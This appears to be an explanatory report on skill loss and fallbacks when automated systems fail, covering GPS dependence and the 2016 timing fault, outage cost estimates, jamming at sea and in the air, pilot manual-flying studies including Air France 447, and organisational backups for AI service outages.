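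Larger reviews have not settled whether GPS use weakens people's navigation ability. The University of Padua's *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* introduces Miola and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier studies. PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction* reports that frequent users in the meta-analysis had only a slightly worse sense of direction and knowledge of their surroundings, and that GPS use may be both a cause and a result of these weaknesses. *How is GPS used?* adds that people who depend on GPS tend to be more anxious about getting lost and less inclined to explore. Either trait could lead someone to use GPS more and also to learn less about new places.

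The evidence that people learn less about a route while GPS guides them is much stronger than the evidence that years of GPS use damage their general ability to navigate. Either effect could leave a driver lost when the signal fails. For example, a courier who has followed a phone around Leeds for two years may have a good spatial memory and still not know the streets.

### The timing fault of January 2016

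GPS also supplies the time. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a precise timestamp, and a receiver compares the signals from several satellites to work out where it is. Many organisations need only the timestamp. The US standards agency NIST (2020) explains that phone networks use it to synchronise calls and data, power companies to run the grid more efficiently, and financial markets to record when each trade took place. Customers of these organisations may not know that the services they use depend on satellites.

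On 25 January 2016, some of the satellites began to broadcast wrong information about the time. GPS keeps its own continuous time, which differs slightly from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's standard. The satellites therefore broadcast the numbers a receiver needs to convert one into the other:

difference = leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (time now − reference time)

A₀ is a fixed difference, normally a few billionths of a second, and A₁ is the rate at which it drifts. The faulty message gave A₀ as −13.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) and the reference time as 11 May 2014, which was 625 days earlier. Over that period, the drift added back about 0.7 microseconds, so a receiver that followed the formula was wrong by 13.0 microseconds. GPS normally keeps the error below 40 billionths of a second, so this error was more than 300 times the usual limit.

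The US Air Force's *Official Press Release* (2016) traced the error to ground software and said it appeared when operators removed the oldest satellite, SVN 23, from the system. Chronos Technology's *26 January 2016 GPS Event* puts the removal at 22:00 UTC. In *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues date the first faulty message to 23:26 and the last correction to 13:11 the next day. Fifteen satellites, half of those available, broadcast the error at some point in those 13¾ hours. After users reported the problem, the Air Force confirmed it at 07:49 UTC, more than eight hours after it began.

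Navigation carried on normally because receivers calculate positions in GPS time, which was still correct, and convert to UTC only when someone needs the time of day. A 13-microsecond error in the satellites' own clocks would have put ships and aircraft far off course, since light travels almost 4 km in that time.

The fault harmed only organisations that used GPS as a clock, and some of them did not notice it. *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) estimates that many thousands of clocks had the wrong time. Kovach and colleagues found that many other receivers had rejected the faulty message. Under the GPS specification, each set of numbers is valid for about six days, so a receiver that checked the date could detect that these were almost two years out of date. At least one satellite with correct numbers was always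 in view from everywhere on Earth. The fault could therefore have affected two phone companies that relied equally on GPS very differently, depending on which receivers they had bought.

The fault also exposed a weakness in a common backup. Many timing systems switch to a good internal clock if the satellite signal disappears, which engineers call holdover. In January 2016 the signal was still present, so a receiver that accepted the faulty message had no trigger to switch to its own clock.

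### What a long outage might cost

GPS has never failed completely for a week, so published estimates of the cost come from models. The research institute RTI estimated for NIST what a 30-day outage would cost the American private sector. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023), from the consultancy London Economics, estimates the cost to Britain of losing satellite navigation (GNSS) for seven days. Both estimates assume that the Russian, Chinese and European systems fail along with GPS. The table shows the main sectors and the totals.

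| Sector | United States, 30 days | United Kingdom, 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | No separate estimate | £3,534m |
| Road transport | $4,137m (commercial fleets) | £1,660m (all drivers) |
| Ships, ports and fishing | $10,411m | £1,500m |
| Phone and data networks | $9,816m | None |
| Location services on phones and other devices | $2,859m | £2m |
| Farming | $15,122m, if in the planting season | £224m |
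| Finance | Negligible | None |
| Total for all sectors | $30,298m, or $45,420m in the planting season | £7,644m |

The British total is about £1 billion a day, or about 18% of a day's GDP, while the American total is about $1 billion a day, or about 2%. It is hard to believe that Britain depends on GPS nine times as heavily as the United States.

Much of the gap exists because the teams counted different losses. Almost half of the British loss is in the emergency services, where staff would struggle to locate callers and send the nearest ambulance. RTI studied the private sector and has no such category. The teams also made different assumptions about backups. RTI expects mobile networks to deteriorate over 30 days as their clocks drift, while London Economics assumed that British networks could survive seven days, up from the five it had judged possible in 2017. Daily losses could therefore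 be much higher in a longer British outage and much lower in a shorter American one.

Flytkjær and Sabri assume that existing backups work as planned, which may be too generous. They also took their interviewees' statements at face value, and they acknowledge that this could make the results too optimistic. They quote the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2011 finding that backups are often "absent, inadequately exercised or inadequately maintained". Their estimate of zero for finance depends on every exchange having a working backup clock.

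RTI estimated the loss to commercial fleets by taking the value of GPS to them in an average month, $4.2 billion, and subtracting a little because drivers trained to waste less fuel would probably keep the habit. This treats a firm that loses GPS as though it had never adopted it. The same method would put the invented support worker's loss at 2.5 cases a day, the gain over a non-user, when the worker actually loses 4 in an outage. A delivery company that no longer has paper maps or drivers who know the area would also lose more than it had gained. RTI thinks its figure is probably too low.

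Its estimate for shipping allows for this problem. RTI estimates that GPS has brought American shipping almost no benefit in the past, because sailors already had adequate tools, including Loran, a network of land-based radio transmitters. Yet it estimates that losing GPS for a month would cost the sector more than $10 billion, because the United States has since switched Loran off. Even if sailors had kept all their old skills, shipping would be worse off in that month than if it had never adopted GPS.

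The British figures allow the same comparison between what GPS is worth in a normal week and what a week without it would cost.

| Use | Benefit in an average week | Loss in a week without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | £3.6m | £4.0m |
| Road navigation | £76m | £1,599m |
| Tracking emergency vehicles and staff | £2.1m | £1,969m |

Aviation would lose little more than it normally gains, since aircraft have other ways to navigate. Road navigation would lose about 21 times its normal gain, partly because lost drivers slow other traffic. The figures for emergency vehicles are hard to accept. If the estimated benefit and loss were both right, one bad week would cancel almost 18 years of benefits, and the service would have been unwise to adopt tracking unless such weeks were extremely rare. The estimated benefit is probably too low or the estimated loss too high.

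The loss from an outage can fall even as use grows. Between the 2017 and 2023 editions of the British report, the estimated annual benefit of road navigation rose by 26% while the estimated loss from an outage fell by 16%, even though the later edition assumed an outage two days longer. Drivers had moved from dedicated satnavs to smartphones, which can also estimate their position from Wi-Fi hotspots and phone masts.

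### Jamming of aircraft and ships

Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals with radio noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make a receiver report the wrong location. Both have become common around war zones, and they provide the closest thing to direct evidence of how people cope without GPS.

The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses data that aircraft record automatically, so it doesn't depend on pilots filing reports.

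| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

About one in 18 flights lost the satellite signal in 2025, assuming none lost it twice. The rate rose by 43% from 2023 to 2025, much less than the 193% increase in incidents reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ for the same period. RTÉ's figure covers regions that include Eastern Europe and the Middle East, where interference is worst, which may explain the difference. IATA also found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover, so a short stretch of jamming can affect much of a flight.

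Losing GPS can disable the warning of high ground ahead, trigger a false order to pull up, or cause an aircraft to broadcast the wrong position to others. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), points out that the plane remains fully controllable. But the crew has to compare several sources of information, change procedures and talk to air traffic control, often without knowing at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft. Flight data that record a safe landing would not show this extra work.

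The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 brought a sudden increase in GPS jamming at sea. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, counts 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of the year, 98% of them in the Gulf (*GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*). The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) puts the number of ships affected in the region in March at about 1,000. If Windward's events largely involved the same ships, each ship accounted for hundreds of them on average.

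Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed during the GPS jamming, but Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) gives missile and drone attacks as the main reason. The collapse is therefore a poor measure of how much shipping depends on GPS. Researchers can rarely isolate the effects of jamming, because the wars that cause it also close airspace, lengthen routes and frighten crews.

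The strait also shows why individual skill may not be enough. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), one ship's experienced crew might get through by looking out of the window. But ships automatically broadcast their positions to one another, and a spoofed ship broadcasts a false one, so a captain who knows where his own ship is can still see tankers in the wrong places on his screen. GPS also sets ships' clocks and helps to regulate their radar, so instruments that seem independent may fail together.

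Interference has probably already contributed to accidents. The tankers *Adalynn* and *Front Eagle* collided off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025, and ABC17 News reports that experts suspect interference played a part, although the operator of *Front Eagle* described the collision only as a "navigational" incident. The Royal Institute of Navigation's January 2026 report draws on surveys of more than 100 experts and 300 captains, according to GPS World's *RIN report*. Captains can describe well how they coped, but a survey can't establish how many accidents would have happened without interference. Also in January 2026, 14 European countries warned the shipping industry about the danger in a joint letter, which Iceland's Ministry of Infrastructure published as *Letter to International Maritime Community on the safety and security risks* (2026).

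### Backups on land, at sea and in the sky

Airlines can cope with so much jamming because aviation kept its older systems. Radio beacons on the ground tell an aircraft its direction and distance from known points. Inertial navigation uses motion sensors to track the aircraft's movement since its last known position, so nobody can jam it, though its errors grow with time. IATA advises airlines to check before departure that beacons and conventional landing procedures will be available, and to train crews to switch to them. Flytkjær and Sabri expect that spoofing near Heathrow would hardly affect arriving flights, because landing procedures there don't use satellites.

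Frequent jamming tests these backups under real conditions, at least on the affected routes. A crew that flies only between airports with little jamming may go years without needing them, so Franklin recommends regular training. Automation may weaken manual flying skills as well as conventional navigation.

Ships have fewer alternatives. The best-known proposal is eLoran, a modern version of Loran, whose powerful transmitters on land are much harder to jam than satellites. The RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) quotes London Economics' earlier estimate that three British masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years. If the masts prevented a tenth of the £7.6 billion loss from a week-long outage, they would pay for themselves provided the chance of such an outage in those 15 years was more than about one in 15. That calculation leaves out the cost of new receivers and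 depends on the £7.6 billion figure being accurate.

Individual firms may still not pay for a worthwhile backup. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that firms' own savings from reliable timing were too small to justify the cost, even where the wider economy would benefit. For example, a phone company whose network fails loses some revenue, but other people bear the harm if an ambulance arrives late as a result.

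Some navies have returned to celestial navigation. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in it in 2015, years after dropping them. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon, then calculates the ship's position, a method no enemy can interfere with. But it requires a clear sky, and even a good result is accurate only to a mile or two, which is enough in the middle of the Atlantic but of little help in a strait 21 miles wide. Flytkjær and Sabri doubt that civilian users could simply return to sextants and paper maps, since many no longer have the equipment or know how to use it.

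A backup also doesn't help a crew that doesn't realise it needs one. In a 2013 experiment that Flytkjær and Sabri describe, researchers from the University of Texas used false signals to steer a superyacht off course, and neither the crew nor the navigation equipment detected it. A drill in which an instructor switches GPS off tests whether sailors can manage without it, but not whether they would notice false signals, because the loss of GPS is obvious. To test that, the instructor would have to feed the ship's display a wrong position without warning and record how long the crew took to check it against the radar, the depth of the water or the coast.

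Flytkjær and Sabri expect the British maritime sector to lose £1.5 billion, mostly from automatic cranes in ports, which they assume would stop with no alternative. Retraining the crane operators would not help unless the cranes also had manual controls.

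## Airline pilots and automated flight

Unlike the automatic cranes in British ports, an airliner has manual controls, so when its automation fails, much depends on whether the crew can still fly it by hand. GPS jamming gives some crews practice at working without part of their equipment, but most of the evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can safely switch off the automation and score each pilot against a known standard.

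### What the automation does

An autopilot moves the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. An autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. Before departure, pilots enter the route into a flight management computer as a list of points, courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. Pilots who fly by hand often still use the flight director, which calculates the control movements they need to make and displays them as bars on a screen. Flying on "raw data" means relying on the basic instruments without these bars.

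Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems of its human operators. Designers automate the routine work and leave people responsible for abnormal conditions, which are rare and require more skill. But people learn to handle a process by controlling it, and automation takes away most of that practice.

Greater reliability makes this worse. Suppose a pilot flies 20 times a month and the autopilot fails once in 100 flights. The pilot has to take over about every five months. If engineers make the autopilot a hundred times more reliable, the same pilot has to take over about once in 40 years. Flying is then much safer overall, but nearly every failure happens to a pilot who has never dealt with one. Bainbridge's argument doesn't establish how quickly skills fade, or whether they all fade at the same rate.

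### Steering and keeping track

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental arithmetic and picturing where the aircraft was. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) built on this experiment in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They investigated whether airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation, had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

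Researchers tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of 17,844 hours' flying experience, in a simulator at NASA. The pilots flew arrivals with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director, and by hand on raw data. They also hand-flew approaches and missed approaches, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Pilots made an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

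During the arrival, pilots missed 5 of 144 targets with the autopilot (3%) and 29 of 288 by hand (10%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three phases, they missed 53 of 672 targets when flying by hand (8%). They did worst at controlling speed during missed approaches, where they missed 14 of 64 targets (22%). Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills rusty but largely intact, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

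The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. They made errors on 27 of 160 tasks (17%). Their altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet, compared with less than 1,000 feet when hand-flying, because they had read the instruction to descend but not followed it. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

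Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments give false readings.

| Failure | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
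| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. On a 747, a device shakes the control column as a stall approaches. During the airspeed failure, this happened an average of 4.6 times per pilot. The first time, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

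In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared hand-eye skills to riding a bike, which people rarely forget once they learn it well. But the pilots may also have kept these skills because they kept using them. Most pilots fly by hand at some stage of every flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, whereas none of the 16 ever practised navigating by beacons alone. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that the type of skill matters, because its pilots had gone without practising either type.

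The 747 study also has no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't prove that anyone had got worse. All 16 pilots said they had once trained extensively with beacons, which makes a loss of navigation skill plausible. Three did not report extensive training with puzzling instrument readings, so some may never have been good at diagnosing them.

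Casner and colleagues think pilots could keep their navigation skills by closely following what the flight management computer does. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that inattention had let their skills fade, but people who are less careful in general might both daydream more and make more mistakes.

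### Recent practice

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, asked whether a pilot's hand-flying depends more on recent practice or career-long experience. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator just after their regular licence check. They flew an approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Examiners rated 78% of them as good and 22% as weaker but tolerable.

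The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the previous month, ranging from none to ten. Those who had flown more of them held their speed more steadily (the number of approaches correlated at −0.44 with variation in speed). Total flying hours were not significantly related to any measure of performance. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long-term experience.

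His statistics support this less clearly than they seem to. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 of 74 measures, and career experience of less automated aircraft to only 6. But the published significance levels match a one-sided test for recent practice and a two-sided test for career experience. A one-sided test looks for an effect in only one direction and can detect it more easily. With two-sided tests for both, the counts would be 5 for recent practice and 6 for career experience, and about 4 would appear significant by chance. The result for speed would still be significant. The strongest correlation was with career experience (−0.51, for rudder movements during the missed approach), but none of the results for career experience concerned how accurately pilots held their speed or path.

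Pilots also have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot. Confident pilots may do so more often, in which case skill would lead to practice as well as result from it.

Comparing pilots by flight schedule depends less on confidence, because long-haul pilots land far less often than those who fly within Europe. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 pilots whom an airline had selected at random, so keen volunteers did not dominate the sample. The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich on raw data. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar describe the four groups in *Stirring the Pot* (2018).

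| Group | Pilots | Average age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. Short-haul captains had left flight school longer ago than long-haul first officers but landed about seven times as often, which made it possible to separate these influences.

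However, the long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots an A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the larger aircraft may still be harder to keep exactly on course. Long-haul pilots also left small errors alone more often. On the vertical part of the approach, they kept correcting in 57% of cases, compared with 78% for short-haul pilots. Part of the gap may therefore come from a habit of tolerating small errors, although the researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible. Testing pilots before and after they transfer between fleets, in the same simulator each time, would help to explain the gap.

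In an earlier paper from the same research programme, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues examined whether the differences would matter in a licence test. They found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains and 2 of 30 short-haul first officers exceeded the permitted deviation. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, but the captains' average deviations were also clearly larger than the first officers'.

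These studies don't establish how often a pilot must practise. Two or three landings a month seem too few to keep hand-flying as precise as 16 do, but nobody in these groups averaged eight, and a landing may include only a minute or two of hand-flying. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months without practice is already too long for navigation and other mental tasks. To find a minimum, an airline could randomly assign pilots to different amounts of hand-flying and test them at intervals.

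### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), published by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, so the autopilot disconnected.

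| Time since autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other says they have lost the speeds, and later asks him several times to descend |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the co-pilot applies full power and keeps raising the nose |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
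| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

In BEA's simulation, if the co-pilot had not touched the controls after the aircraft lost its speed readings, it would have rolled slowly to the left but its altitude would have changed little. The emergency procedure was to switch off the automatic systems and set a fixed nose angle and engine power, but neither co-pilot called for it. The actual aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

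The equipment also gave the pilots misleading cues. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes directed the pilot to climb. The stall warning was even more confusing. The software rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. He apparently responded at least twice by raising the nose.

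His recent flying resembled that of the long-haul pilots in the simulator studies. In the previous 30 days, he had flown 61 hours and landed once. But BEA's findings point more to a skill he had never learned than to one he had lost. He had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator four months earlier, but neither co-pilot had any in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. At cruising height, an aircraft flies much closer to its stall angle, so the same movement of the controls leaves less room for error.

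Investigators studied this crew because the flight ended in disaster, so the accident can't show how common such weaknesses are. BEA also examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them and the stall warning sounded on nine, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the emergency procedure either. The number of crews that failed to follow it would therefore greatly overstate the number in serious danger.

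Thirteen safe flights are too few to show that the danger was small. If each crew had independently had a 20% chance of losing control, all 13 would still have kept control about 5% of the time. The 13 also include only flights for which BEA had enough data, and crews may not have reported every similar event. To estimate how common a skill loss is, researchers need a representative group of pilots who all face the same failure, as in the random sample that flew the approach to Munich.

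### How airlines test pilots

Airlines test whether their pilots can fly by hand before a failure requires it, using manual flying exercises in the simulator sessions that pilots attend for recurrent training and licence renewal. The pilots in the Munich tests had four simulator sessions a year. In the 12 months before the Air France accident, the more experienced co-pilot had two training sessions, two base checks, a check on a normal flight and two ground courses.

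Several features of the job make it possible to test what pilots can do without automation. A landing approach on raw data is a well-defined manoeuvre, and the instruments record how far a pilot strays from the correct path. To pass on a precision approach, the pilot must keep the pointers within one dot of the centre on the cockpit display. A simulator can reproduce the same weather and engine failure for every pilot. Each pilot also holds a personal licence, so a good colleague or a successful airline can't make up for an individual's failure. By contrast, few people who write or program with AI have an agreed test of what they can do without it.

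Examiners' ratings still involve judgement, but they can be consistent. Two examiners independently rated 16 of the flights in Ebbatson's study, and for 15 of them they agreed on whether the pilot was good or merely tolerable.

Passing a check is weaker evidence that a pilot could fly equally well on any other day. All the pilots in Ebbatson's study had just passed one, yet examiners rated more than a fifth of them as notably weaker than the rest. The long-haul captains who exceeded the licence limits also attended regular simulator sessions, although their last two had focused on decision-making. Their autopilot failed unexpectedly towards the end of a simulated night flight, whereas pilots know when a licence check is coming and can prepare.

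Some airlines collect "first look" data, which records how pilots fly a manoeuvre without a briefing. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study that used these records to assess five basic manoeuvres, including an engine failure during take-off, all flown using raw instrument data. The study concluded that pilots had not maintained the level of skill they thought they had, and some airlines responded by adding simulator sessions. Pilots are not always overconfident, however. In Ebbatson's study, 77% thought that flying automated aircraft had weakened their skills.

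The rules also require pilots to have flown recently. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who haven't flown for almost two years are still allowed to fly in good visibility without passengers, but after six months they are no longer allowed to fly on instruments. Air France's more experienced co-pilot had last landed an A330 in early March, so he flew the outward trip to Rio to keep his qualification current. The trip met the requirement, but a routine flight with the autopilot on gave him no practice at flying manually at cruising altitude.

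Many airlines also let pilots switch off some of the automation on passenger flights. This gives them practice in real conditions, but it can go wrong. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They had set up the flight director incorrectly and didn't descend when they should have, so they turned the flight director off and continued using raw instrument data. The pilot could not stabilise the approach, and the tail hit the runway. Simulators are safer for practice, but they can't fully reproduce the surprise of a real failure.

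Outside inspections reveal little about how well all this works. BEA found that the French authorities inspected Air France about 80 times a year, roughly once every 4,000 flights, compared with about once every 1,000 flights for a small airline with five long-haul aircraft. Crews also knew what inspectors expected and generally behaved accordingly. Before the accident, in-flight inspections had led to no specific comments to Air France. Yet the airline's internal safety review found that the flying skills of long-haul pilots and of those who had come straight from training were "sometimes poor". It also found weaknesses in how crews understood system failures.

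Those weaknesses are harder to test than hand-flying. BEA reported that instructors had no common standard for judging how well a crew worked together, so their assessments varied. Pilots also learn to recognise standard exercises. Someone who has rehearsed an airspeed failure may respond correctly when told that one is coming, but not recognise it at night among a dozen other warnings. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study struggled most with this kind of task, and the crew of Air France 447 struggled with it too. An airline could test it by varying the failures and not announcing them, but examiners would then find it harder to hold pilots who faced different problems to the same pass mark.

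## How organisations keep working when a system fails

An airline can test whether each pilot can land by hand, but individual skill is only part of what keeps an organisation working. An office whose staff can all write letters without AI will still fall behind if it has too few people or they can't open the customers' files. An organisation that loses its AI system has five main options, and it must prepare for each of them before the outage.

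| Fallback | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Another AI supplier | A contract with enough capacity, software that works with either model, and instructions tested on both |
| A smaller model on the organisation's own computers | Suitable hardware, someone to maintain it, and tests of which tasks it does well enough |
| A simpler automated process | Templates or fixed rules, and a recent copy of the data |
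| Manual work by trained staff | Enough people with recent practice, and forms and records they can reach |
| Stopping the service | A decision about what to stop first, a way to tell customers, and somewhere else to send urgent cases |

Switching to another supplier's model comes closest to maintaining normal service. But instructions that work well with one model may give poor results with another, so a firm has to test both on its own tasks. Sometimes a different model from the same supplier is enough. Schoon noted that, on 3 September 2026, most Claude models had recovered while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing. Software that could use only Opus 5 would have stayed down longer than software that could switch to another Claude model.

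Evidence about how well firms switch AI models or suppliers during an outage is weak. The developers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 switched easily, but to another model from the same company. A vendor claimed that many people added a second chatbot after the June 2025 outage, but gave no data. The software firm Prepr lost its AI interface that day and its AI features failed, but the times on its public notice don't show whether it tried another supplier. A company that sells switching software could count the requests it redirected, though its customers would still need to check whether the replies were usable.

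A model run on the firm's own computers keeps working if the supplier or the internet connection fails. It may be good enough to sort incoming emails but not to answer them. It also depends on the firm's own network, so it is little help if that network fails.

Simpler software can keep a few essential functions going. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for about 90 minutes to upgrade it. Staff used one emergency program to look up records and another to prescribe. They issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. The shutdown was an easy test because it began at 2 am and every department knew about it in advance.

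An organisation that falls back on manual work usually has to either add people or do less. Suppose 20 support workers together resolve 200 cases a day with an AI assistant and 120 without it. The office would need 34 people to resolve all 200 by hand. Deciding beforehand which cases are urgent is cheaper. If 100 are urgent, the existing staff can finish those and leave most of the others until the assistant returns.

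Stopping can be the right choice when nobody knows whether the remaining equipment is safe. After a cyberattack in 2021, an Israeli hospital halted planned operations until it had confirmed that its ventilators, monitors and operating theatres were undamaged.

### What a second supplier adds

A supplier that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month (0.005 × 720 hours). If a second supplier is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at once 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about one minute a month.

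Shared faults change this result completely. Write q for the share of time each supplier is down and c for the share of time when a common fault takes down both. Each supplier's separate faults then account for q − c, and the share of time when both are down is approximately

c + (q − c)².

Suppose two suppliers are each down 0.5% of the time, including 0.2% when a shared fault takes out both. If their other failures are independent, both will be down at once 0.2009% of the time, or about 1.4 hours a month. Nearly all of that comes from the shared fault, so adding a third supplier with the same weakness would barely help.

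| Arrangement | Time with no working supplier in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 3.6 hours |
| Two suppliers that fail independently | About 1 minute |
| Two suppliers with a shared fault 0.2% of the time | About 1.4 hours |
| Three suppliers with the same shared fault | About 1.4 hours |

A firm can't work out c from the availability percentages that suppliers publish. If two suppliers are each down for 3.6 hours, their outages might overlap completely or not at all, so the firm has to compare when they failed. ChatGPT and Claude were down together for at least 34 minutes on 3 September 2026, about as much overlap as independent failures would cause in two and a half years.

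The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to switch. If the 3.6 hours consist of six 36-minute failures, and staff need ten minutes to notice each one and switch, the firm loses an hour a month even if the second supplier never fails.

Backups that work differently are less likely to fail together. When a cyberattack hit the University of Vermont Medical Center in October 2020, the hospital lost its phones, email, patient records and pharmacy system. According to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, the software for planning radiation treatment survived because it ran on Unix, a different operating system. Staff could still take scans and send them directly to it, but the loss of other systems meant they had already had to cancel treatments.

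### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals have long experience of losing computer systems. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites an urban emergency department that lost its electronic records 12 times between May 2016 and December 2017, for 58 hours in total. If that period covered 20 full months, the records were available 99.6% of the time, much like ChatGPT in the summer of 2026. Hospital failures are better evidence about how fallback plans work than about how much harm an AI outage would do, because a hospital without its records lacks information about its patients, while an office without a chatbot usually still has its files.

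Ordinary failures of electronic health records seem to slow care moderately. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which surgical patients affected by a failure spent 10% longer in the operating room, and 4% longer in hospital afterwards, than unaffected patients.

Cyberattacks can last much longer. In October 2021, ransomware (malicious software that locks computers so that criminals can demand payment) shut staff out of every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, the 546-bed Israeli hospital that halted planned operations. In *When all computers shut down*, Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024) compared the eight weeks after the attack with the same weeks of 2019.

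| Weekly average | 2019 | After the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 243 | 143 | −41% |
| Outpatient scans and X-rays | 2,526 | 2,014 | −20% |
| Emergency room admissions | 2,480 | 2,084 | −16% |
| Outpatient visits | 6,640 | 5,801 | −13%, not significant |
| Births | 86 | 79 | −9%, not significant |
| Heart catheterisations | 26.9 | 27.6 | +3%, not significant |

Abbou and colleagues conclude that the attack did not reduce births, outpatient visits or heart catheterisations, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart. The conclusion about outpatient visits is doubtful, because they fell by 13%, which only just missed statistical significance in a comparison of a few weeks. The pandemic may explain some of the changes since 2019. Operations fell partly because the hospital postponed planned procedures and sent complicated cases elsewhere, so the fall doesn't measure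 how many operations staff could have done using paper records.

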